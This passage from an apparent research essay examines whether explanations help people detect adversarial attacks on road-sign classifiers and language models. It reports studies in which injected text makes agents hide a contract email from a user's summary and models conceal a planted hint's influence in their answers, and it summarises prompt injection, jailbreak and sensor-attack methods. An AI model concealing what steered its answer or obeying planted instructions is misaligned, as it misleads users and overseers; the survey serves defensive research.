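Participants had almost no trouble recognising the altered sign. They expected AI to find it slightly harder, but still to recognise it in most cases. Garcia and colleagues call this a large overestimate, because Eykholt's classifier never recognised the sign. That is fair for Eykholt's classifier, which the attackers knew in full. It may be less fair for cars on the road, since Eykholt's stickers failed against most of the production cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested. The participants could be roughly right about a car they might buy, but badly wrong if an attacker has studied its software.

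In the same survey, people who said they understood AI well also tended to trust it more, but their self-reported understanding had no significant correlation with how well they thought AI would cope with the altered sign. This is a reason to distinguish trust from understanding. In a related experiment with several road signs and two kinds of attack, Garcia, Chen and colleagues again found that people rated the AI as less capable than themselves.

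Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 American car owners about two attacks, an altered stop sign and a "dirty road" patch. The patch looks like marks on the road surface and makes a car's lane-keeping software steer out of its lane. Each participant also watched one 11-second video of a simulated attack. In the dirty-road video, the car veered left and hit an oncoming truck. In the stop-sign video, it overshot the sign without an accident.

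The participants could tell the altered sign and road from normal ones, but on average they leaned towards thinking the AI would cope, especially with the dirty road. After watching the videos, they did not think an attack had caused either incident. Some thought the patch on the road was ice or water. They wanted to take control in both cases, more so in the dirty-road video, where the car had just crashed.

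A driver can respond well to an attack without recognising it. If she takes the wheel because she thinks the road is icy, she is as safe as if she had suspected an attacker. Her mistake matters only if it leads her to expect the car to cope. In the user study for *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), most drivers did not treat the dirty patches as too much for automated lane-keeping to handle.

People respond more strongly to more obvious tampering. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports a test in which 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and imagined that they were driving. When they saw an image of a physical adversarial patch from earlier research, 80 percent said they would take over. The patches designed for the paper's own attack were nearly invisible to them. Drivers can see little sign of such attacks, so a warning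 or an explanation would be most valuable there, if the car could produce one.

When asked what information they would need to take over safely, Zhang's participants mentioned warnings and AI explanations, among other things. The survey didn't test whether explanations would have improved anyone's decisions.

### Explanations in automated driving

Much of the interest in explanations for automated cars comes from concern about trust. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this research, describes explanations as one way to build the confidence people will need before they accept automated cars. It also stresses that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. Otherwise, people may use a system where it doesn't work or ignore one that does.

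Calibrated trust is a sensible aim, but an attack makes it harder to achieve because a car's record on ordinary signs is a poor guide to how it will read an altered one. An explanation that raises a driver's trust in general would make her slower to doubt the car's reading of the altered sign. Experiments that report only higher trust therefore provide little evidence about security, and the increase might even count against the explanation.

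Simulator studies can measure how drivers behave, and their results are mixed. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang tested 39 drivers and found that they preferred more information, but that it might slow their response to road hazards. In some other simulator tests, more information shortened the time drivers needed to take over. In *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, Xie and Yuan found that the most useful information depended on the driver's experience.

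These studies concern ordinary hazards, but at least one experiment has tested whether explanations help drivers during adversarial attacks. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues used a simulator to study Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over when it can't continue. Different drivers faced different attacks, with or without an explanation. The benefit of explanations appeared to vary by type of attack, but this finding is preliminary and comes with no figures for the size of the benefit. This is the right kind of test, but until fuller results appear it is only a hint that explanations may help against some attacks and not others.

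### The seconds a driver has

Participants in Nguyen's experiment were told to expect about 50 minutes for 45 questions, including five for practice. That allows about a minute for each picture, far more time than drivers have.

According to *Dirty Road Can Attack*, a driver who recognises the hazard at least 2.5 seconds before the attack takes full effect can usually still take over in time. If she has to read an explanation first, the car must show it earlier. Take the eleven-word rationale "Speed Limit 45, because of black digits on a white rectangle". At an assumed reading speed of four words per second, it takes 2.75 seconds to read. Adding the 2.5 seconds she needs to take over gives

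$$2.75+2.5=5.25 \text{ seconds}.$$

In the takeover research that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite, drivers had four or seven seconds' warning. With four seconds, this driver would be 1.25 seconds short. With seven, she would have 1.75 seconds left to look at the sign and decide whether the car had misread it. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different situations and assumes that she is already looking at the display, which real drivers may not be.

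A shorter message would leave more time. "Reading 45", which gives the output without a reason, takes about half a second, and a plain alarm takes even less.

Alarms and takeover requests both depend on the car detecting that something is wrong. Studies of takeovers usually start from a request, because a Level 3 car is supposed to issue one when it reaches its limits. But a classifier under attack may assign high confidence to its wrong answer. Nothing would then trigger a request, and the car would display any explanation as it does for other signs. The driver would have to be reading the explanations of ordinary signs already to notice the bad one.

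## Written reasons from language models under attack

A language model generates text, so it can give reasons for its answers without a separate explanation method. But an attack that changes the model's answer can also change its stated reasons.

### How the attacks differ from attacks on images

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes this as a form of social engineering, like phishing. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden instructions to approve it, and the model follows them.

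This works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advises them to limit what a system can do once an injection succeeds. OpenAI also calls prompt injection a long-term challenge.

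In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to make the model break its developer's rules. Showing this user an explanation protects nobody, because the user wants the forbidden output. Only the company running the model could use the explanation as a defence.

An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep the change small, but text planted in a document can be long and legible. The user may still miss it, because people often give a model a document to avoid reading it themselves. The damage can also go beyond a wrong label, because many language models now work as agents that can use tools, for instance to send emails or edit files.

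### When the misled model writes the reason

If a classifier's outputs come with explanations, an attacker has to find an input that produces both a wrong output and a normal-looking explanation. With a language model, the attacker can ask for both in text planted in the model's input.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants controlled one passage in something an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final response also had to meet set criteria, such as giving the user no sign of the attack. In one scenario, a user asks about urgent emails, and the misled agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise ordinary summary.

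The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3 percent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, though using it might have helped them resist. But even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can send many emails.

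Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text may reveal an attack that is not apparent from the answer. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant tasks, such as maths problems, in the prompts of six models. They used another language model to sort the responses to successful attacks. In 30 to 75 percent of these responses, depending on the model, the model showed the planted task in its reasoning but hid the task's influence in its answer. In 2 to 56 percent, it acknowledged the influence in both. In the rest, it switched to the planted task without comment.

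DeepSeek-R1 hid the influence most often, in 75 percent of cases, and openly acknowledged it in only 6 percent. Someone who read only its answers would usually have missed the attack, but would have had a good chance of noticing it by reading the reasoning as well.

Asking a model what it was told to do may not help either. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a small study, planted false beliefs about the user's request in several models. One prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone, but the planted topic was a quark. The model reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about one. When made to quote the request, models nearly always gave the planted topic, and 95 of 96 haikus were about it. The reasoning, the answer and the quotation all agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

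### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers usually test written reasoning by adding a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and others found in 2023 that such cues, including an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's output without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

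Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who reports these earlier results, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If it switches to the hinted option, the case counts as influenced.
4. Another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

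The faithfulness rate is

$$\frac{\text{influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}} .$$

Because the hints always point to wrong options, each influenced case resembles a small successful attack. The 12 models answered 498 questions with each kind of hint. Excluding one kind that only reordered the options, hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not reliably more faithful.

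A defender most needs to know how often a hint causes a wrong answer without the model acknowledging the hint. The first and last columns below are calculated from Young's counts, which cover 5,976 runs for each kind of hint.

| What the hint claims | Model switches to the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, if the model switches | Model switches without acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
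| The model gave this answer before | 11% | 35.5% | 7% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% | 16% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 26% | 69.9% | 8% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% | 11% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 54% | 79.4% | 11% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint about a previous answer, but that hint rarely changed their answers. The professor hint would be more useful to an attacker because it caused more than twice as many unacknowledged wrong answers.

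These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. A different method, which searched for keywords and gave unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3 percent with this method and 53.9 percent with the main judge. The keyword search counted any matching mention of the professor, while the main judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion.

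DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8 percent in this study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model may have changed. None of these rates should therefore be treated as a fixed property of a model.

The gap between reasoning and answers appears here too. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found no meaningful link between this gap and the length of the reasoning. Companies that run leading models often don't show users the full reasoning, so users may see only the answer, which is less informative.

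### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happened inside a large network, so it may leave out the hint and still report other things that mattered.

To check this, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the failed cases passed this second test, and in one setting 60 percent did. The main experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

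They also generated many responses to each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata. Some omissions therefore seem to happen by chance because the summary is short, while others usually recur across repeated attempts.

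Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. That matters less to a defender, because an explanation that omits the planted text gives no warning of the attack, even if everything in it is true. An investigator could generate 16 responses and check whether any of them mentions the planted text, but an ordinary user normally sees only one response.

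When the reasoning does mention the cue, it can show the reader exactly what to doubt. For example, "The metadata lists B as the answer" explains the model's answer without justifying it, so the reader still has to check whether the metadata is right.

### Safety classifiers that write a rationale

Developers often use a separate model, called a guardrail, to label prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. Some guardrails write a rationale before giving their verdict. This rationale has an advantage over one from the model under attack, because an attack that misleads that model does not necessarily mislead the guardrail. However, the guardrail reads the same text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

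Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a guardrail to reason before giving its verdict, using about 127,000 examples containing 460,000 reasoning steps. On average, their largest model beat LLaMA Guard 3 8B, which gives its verdict directly, by 20.84 percent on F1, a score that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful items and most of its alarms are right. But the two systems differ in more than their use of reasoning, so this comparison can't show what caused the gain.

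Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, separated the two by training versions of the same model on the same examples, with and without the rationales:

| Model | F1 with rationale | F1 without rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |

Another classifier, which is about a third the size of the Llama model and cannot write rationales, scored 82.90. It used about a hundredth of the computation of a guardrail that reasons first. The rationales therefore added nothing to accuracy in this experiment, though Na says the benchmarks may have been too easy for reasoning to help.

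Na also suspects that the guardrail determines its verdict before writing the rationale, because generating a new rationale changed the verdict only about 5 percent of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, since someone who works through a sound argument twice will also reach the same conclusion. The model's internal state provides better evidence. A simple program that could read the verdict from that state at the end of the rationale could also read it near the beginning.

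One researcher conducted this study on small models, using benchmarks of fixed examples rather than an adaptive attacker. The study also did not examine whether the rationales help people. A moderator might use one to handle an appeal even if it did not improve accuracy. But the moderator couldn't assume that it gave the real basis for the verdict, because a guardrail's verdict need not depend on the rationale it writes. The rationale-extracting text classifiers discussed earlier, by contrast, base their predictions only on the passages they select.

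### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning has clearer benefits when the model under attack uses it to work out its own answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker controlled a passage they had been told to ignore. The attacker might try to make them answer 42, or give the correct answer plus one. In another test, the models looked up facts on a web page that contained planted instructions. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. A version of o1 that accepts images also classified adversarial images more accurately when it reasoned more.

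Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break its rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

More reasoning didn't help much when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could often reword a harmful request to sound innocent, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to the grading, since an answer to the reworded request might no longer break the rules.

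Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in models with public weights. As they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 percent to about 75 percent. The prompts had told it to ignore instructions in the data, so the extra reasoning probably helped it apply a rule it already had. Extra reasoning again brought no clear gain on harmful requests. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

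These results didn't depend on anyone reading the reasoning. A developer could hide it from users and keep the whole benefit, so the results support letting models reason but don't show that explanations protect people.

Showing the reasoning can even create a risk. Wu and colleagues also looked for unsafe content in the reasoning itself, whatever the final answer was. By that measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20 percent with 16,000. A longer text has more chances to include something it shouldn't. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of doing so, given the text so far, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens does so at least once is at least

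$$1-(1-p)^L .$$

With $p=0.0001$, this is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The danger is real if the prompt contains a secret, such as a password, and the attacker can read the reasoning. The danger is less clear for planted instructions, because the model may repeat one in its reasoning and still answer safely, and the repetition might alert someone to the attack.

### Detectors that read activations

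A detector can also ignore what the model writes and examine its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. *Get my drift?* (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to notice when a document has shifted a model away from the user's task. If $a_0$ stands for the activations after the model reads the user's request and $a_1$ for those after it has also read the document, a linear probe raises an alarm when

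$$w\cdot(a_1-a_0)+b>t ,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the defender chooses the threshold $t$. The probes performed well on attacked documents like those used in training and on other kinds. The researchers also tested planted questions on the same topic as the surrounding text, in case the probes were only noticing a sudden change of subject.

Activations can also help predict whether an attack will succeed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) studied jailbreaks in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, and measured how strongly the model's activations represented that text as genuine reasoning. Across 626 attempts grouped by this measure, the attack succeeded 9 percent of the time in the lowest group and 90 percent in the highest.

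*DriftNet* (2026) describes other probes that predicted, with an AUC above 0.90 on eight models, whether a model had read planted instructions. It also cites a warning that near-perfect scores can come from incidental differences between clean and attacked examples, a problem that may also affect detectors for images. Such a probe needs access to the model's internals, so users of a closed model can't run it.

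Activations have one advantage over written reasons. An attacker can plant text that instructs a model to give a particular reason, but to avoid a probe, the attacker has to find text that also leaves the activations looking normal. An adaptive attacker might manage this, since Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have got past defences previously reported to have let no attacks through.

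As with more reasoning, the benefit doesn't depend on showing anyone an explanation, because a system could block a suspicious document automatically. A user who saw the probe's score would learn that something might be wrong, but not what the document had made the model do.

### Sources and proofs that the user can check

Fok and Weld argued that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an answer only if it lets them verify the answer. Language models can often give such explanations, because many of their claims rest on documents that a user can open.

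Researchers measure citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall, the share of claims that the citations fully support. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and has twelve citations. If nine citations support their claims, precision is 75 percent. If six claims have full support, recall is 60 percent.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) describes earlier research by Liu and others, which found that AI search systems often cite sources that don't support their claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, warns that a citation doesn't prove that the source is credible or supports the claim. Citations are therefore useful mainly to readers who open the sources and check them.

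Checking the sources an answer cites can take a lot of work. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. Of the 2,848 answers, 91.2 percent cited sources, with an average of nine citations each. If each citation took one minute to check, a typical answer would take nine minutes.

Checking a citation also helps only if the source is trustworthy. If an attacker plants a web page containing a false claim, a model could repeat the claim and cite the page accurately, and the citation would pass both tests.

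For some questions, a model can provide a calculation or proof instead. Young describes Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. Suppose a ticket costs £12, children pay half, and a user asks what two adults and a child should pay. The program would calculate $2\times12+6=30$. If planted text made the model treat the child as an adult, the program would return 36. The program would be a faithful account of how the wrong answer was produced, but the user could find the mistake by comparing the short calculation with the question.

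Formal proofs work similarly. Software can check every step without trusting the model that wrote the proof, but a person still has to check that it proves the statement they wanted. Young notes that translating a question into a program is not feasible for open-ended reasoning, which includes much of what people ask language models.

A check can defeat an attack without revealing how the attack worked. In Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic test, a user with a calculator would catch every answer that was one too high. A user could also check an agent's actions, for instance by opening the mailbox and finding the email about the deadline marked as read. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues say these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. Software could identify the harmful actions in their competition because the organisers had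 specified them in advance, but a user wouldn't know which action to look for.

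## What can justify relying on an output

When an answer comes with a calculation or a quoted source, a user can check it without knowing whether anyone has attacked the model. A car's reading of a road sign comes with nothing like that, so believing it requires other grounds. These might be a mathematical guarantee about the model, other evidence about the road, a detector with a safe response, or tests.

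### Randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's output for a particular input. Randomized smoothing can provide one for any image classifier:

1. Software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$.
2. The classifier labels each noisy copy.
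3. The system outputs the label with the most votes.
4. From the votes, the software estimates $p_A$, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$, the probability that it gets the runner-up.
5. It calculates the radius

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(F(p_A)-F(p_B)\big),$$

where $F$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. Any change with an $\ell_2$ size below $R$ leaves the output the same. With $s=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values of $F$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64.

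The method works because a small change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how badly any classifier with the same vote shares could do on the new cloud. With two labels, the winning label's probability after a change $d$ is at least

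$$\Phi\!\left(F(p_A)-\frac{\lVert d\rVert_2}{s}\right).$$

In the example, a change of size 0.5 could reduce the winning class's share of the vote from 90 to 61 percent, which is still a majority. Only a change of at least 0.64 could reduce it to 50 percent. The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier or the method of attack, so the guarantee also covers adaptive attackers. Adversarial training does not provide this guarantee.

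The software can't calculate $p_A$ exactly, so it uses a deliberately low estimate, which still has a small chance of being too high. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of this error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the estimate is 99.93 percent, which limits the radius to 1.6 for $s=0.5$. Ten times as many copies would raise that limit to only 1.9.

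This much sampling is far too slow for a car approaching a sign. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet photograph, which amounts to more than 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 photographs, or almost two minutes each.

### How much models can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which it can certify a given radius. On ImageNet, smoothing has improved considerably:

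| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with noise removal (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Noise removal and a retrained classifier (2024) | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Noise removal and training on its worst errors (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% |

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) made the largest gain. It used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. The cleaned picture can differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier, so Hedayatnia and colleagues trained their classifier on the worst of these errors. They reached 74 percent, but tested on only 100 ImageNet photographs. The standard error is therefore about four points, and the result is not clearly better than the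 71.9 percent in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024).

Another approach avoids sampling by building a network whose scores can't change faster than a known rate $L$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that if the top score exceeds the second by $M$, no change of $\ell_2$ size up to

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt2}$$

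can alter the label. With $L=1$ and $M=1$, the radius is 0.71. The certificate takes a single run of the network and involves no chance, but these networks are much less accurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built one with two billion parameters. It reached 22.4 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, and labelled only 41.0 percent of unaltered photographs correctly.

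All of these radii are small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of eight of the usual 255 steps in every value has an $\ell_2$ size of about 12, which is 19 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. A sticker that covers 1 percent of the picture and changes the values there by half the full range has a size of about 19, which is 30 times that radius. Such a certificate would therefore give no protection against the stickers on the stop sign.

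Certificates are even less suited to language models. These models are built on transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with a known $L$ that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Instructions hidden in a document are also too large a change for a certificate to cover.

### A certificate for a wrong answer

Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows an output is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that the model will also be wrong about all sufficiently similar images.

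For the 100-feature classifier, the certified radius is the score's distance from zero, because its weight vector has length 1. The radius was 0.4 before the attack and 0.6 after it, so the wrong answer has a larger certified radius than the right one had. The attack had a size of 1.0, well outside the original radius of 0.4.

A certificate can still help to justify an output if the defender knows how much an attacker could have changed the image. Suppose no attacker can make a change larger than $\varepsilon$, and the image that arrives has a certified radius above $\varepsilon$. The unaltered image must then lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label. The model's record on ordinary images is therefore again a good reason to believe the output.

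In the example, the radius of 0.6 would rule out interference by an attacker limited to changes of 0.5. The real attacker could make changes of 1.0, and the defender could not learn this from the certificate. The guarantee therefore depends on the defender's assumption about the attacker, which is hard to justify for physical objects such as road signs.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the classifier

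A car that misreads a stop sign may still have good reasons to stop. A map could contradict the reading, and laser or radar could detect crossing traffic. Lohn adds that the car could notice other cars stopping, or use the general knowledge that junctions usually have stop signs. None of this requires anyone to understand why the classifier went wrong.

A map provides evidence about the sign, while a laser provides evidence about whether it is safe to continue, which matters most to the passengers. But the map may be out of date, and a laser can't detect a car hidden behind a building. Lohn addresses the second problem with a rule that the car never crosses a blind junction at high speed.

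Adding a check helps only if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the first one. If $A$ means that an attack fools the sign reader and $B$ means that the second check misses the error, the attack gets past both with probability

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose that stickers fool the sign reader half the time. If a laser-based check misses 10 percent of those cases, the attack gets past both 5 percent of the time. If the check is instead another image classifier, and the same stickers fool it in 80 percent of those cases, the attack gets past both 40 percent of the time, so the second classifier prevents only a fifth of the failures.

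The second case is realistic for images, because an attack on one classifier often fools others too. But Lohn says it would be harder to make them all give the same wrong answer. Two classifiers may therefore both be wrong and still disagree, which would warn of a possible attack. This makes a second classifier more useful for detecting an attack than for confirming an answer.

Checks that fail independently in ordinary use may fail together under attack. Rain may affect a camera and leave a map untouched, but an attacker can choose to tamper with both. Lohn warns that attackers can compromise several systems or look for a single point of failure, such as the program that combines the sensor readings. The best second check is one that the attacker would need different access or skills to corrupt. For example, an attacker who can fool a camera with stickers would still need access to the car's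 computer to change its map.

When two checks conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The camera might be right if road workers put up a temporary sign that morning. The car therefore needs a rule for what to do when the checks disagree, such as following the lower of two speed limits.

### Detecting an attack and falling back

In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov argue that detecting attacks and responding to them by other means is much easier than building models that withstand them. They think the most practical defence will often be an alarm that switches the system to a more cautious way of operating. For a car, that may mean warning the driver and stopping safely.

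One of their examples is an attack that chooses inputs to make a model run as slowly as possible. Such attacks can slow language-processing systems by factors of hundreds or thousands. The operator can defend against them without understanding how they work by setting a hard limit on the time and energy the system spends on each input.

Wrong labels are harder to detect because they produce no sign as obvious as a long delay. Adaptive attacks have evaded many proposed detectors, and detectors that rely on explanations have mostly been tested only against attackers who didn't take the detector into account. The evidence therefore doesn't show that these attacks are easy to detect in general. But a detector that catches some attacks can still be useful if responding to an alarm is safe and takes few resources.

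Anderson and Shumailov describe a detector of their own, the Taboo Trap:

1. The developer selects some internal activations or outputs and declares them taboo. The selection serves as a secret key.
2. The developer trains the model to do its task without producing any taboo value on the training data.
3. In use, software watches for taboo values. If there are enough of them, it raises an alarm.
4. Different copies of the model get different keys, so an attack that works on one copy may set off the alarm on another.

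The idea is that adversarial examples push a network into states it never enters on ordinary inputs. Unlike an explanation-based detector, the Taboo Trap uses training to increase this difference, and nobody has to interpret the activations. The keys also make it harder to attack a whole fleet of cars with one sticker design.

A taboo value shows only that the input is unlike the training data, so an unusual but genuine sign might set off the alarm too. An attacker who obtains a copy of the model and its key could also search for a change that alters the label and avoids the taboo values. Avoiding them is an extra condition on the attack, like keeping the explanation normal. Anderson and Shumailov give no figures for how many attacks the trap catches or how many ordinary inputs it flags. They cite a follow-up, *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), but it comes from the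 same research group, so it isn't an independent test.

Whether to fall back after an alarm depends on what a false alarm costs. Let $q$ be the share of alarms that are real, $H$ the harm that the fallback prevents when there is an attack, and $c$ the cost of falling back for no reason. The fallback is worthwhile on average if

$$qH>(1-q)\,c .$$

With the illustrative detector described earlier, about 1 alarm in 1,065 was real. Responding to its alarms would be justified only if the harm prevented by responding to a real one were more than 1,064 times the harm caused by responding to a false one. Slowing down slightly near a junction might meet that condition. An emergency stop on a motorway probably wouldn't, because stopping there is dangerous.

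Anderson and Shumailov say that some countries already require automated vehicles to have a basic safety system that slows the car and stops it in its lane when the software is confused. They add that this is much harder than it looks, because cars in road works often can't identify their lane.

They also identify a new kind of attack, which they call stress jamming, that such a fallback makes possible. An attacker who can't make cars crash could put altered images all over a city, so that every passing car slows down or stops. The alarms would all be correct, but traffic would still come to a halt. A safe fallback protects passengers from a wrong output, but it also lets attackers take the system out of use.

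### Tests, and how explanations can help with them

Most people who rely on a model do so because someone has tested it. If a classifier labels 3,000 randomly chosen signs without a mistake, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such signs is below 1 in 1,000. This result is a good reason to believe the classifier's reading of the next ordinary sign, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier reads altered ones.

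Developers and outside testers can also attack the model themselves, but Brau and colleagues note that testing it on known cases guarantees nothing about changes that nobody tried.

Explanations can improve testing by suggesting what to try. For example, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced LIME, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. When 27 graduate students saw a sample of its predictions, 10 said they trusted it. After they also saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

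This is evidence that explanations can expose a fault, though snow is easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant. Julius Adebayo and others tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on artificial cues, then examined whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't already know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues such as a blurred background, which a heat map can't easily show. Some attribution methods also pointed to cues the model didn't use.

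A planted trigger can be even harder to find. A poisoned model may use the same cues as a sound one until the trigger appears in an image, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of its output on an ordinary image may not show anything unusual. People using the Carnegie Mellon tool avoided this problem by looking for the trigger in adversarial examples rather than in explanations of ordinary images.

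In both successful cases, people used explanations or altered images to form a suspicion. A developer who suspects that a model relies on snow to identify wolves can test it on images of wolves without snow, correct the training data and test it again. If the model passes the second test, the developer has grounds for relying on it. Heat maps that show no fault wouldn't be enough, because the explanation method may have missed it.

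*Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Commission's research service (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), treats transparency and reliability as separate but complementary topics. It describes explainability as highly important for assessing a model's reliability and how it might fail. It also recommends standard methods for assessing robustness, to determine which conditions a model can handle given its training data, type and context of use. An explanation might help an assessor identify those conditions, but the assessor would still have to measure the model's performance under them.

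### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates these matters. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Three of its articles are relevant here:

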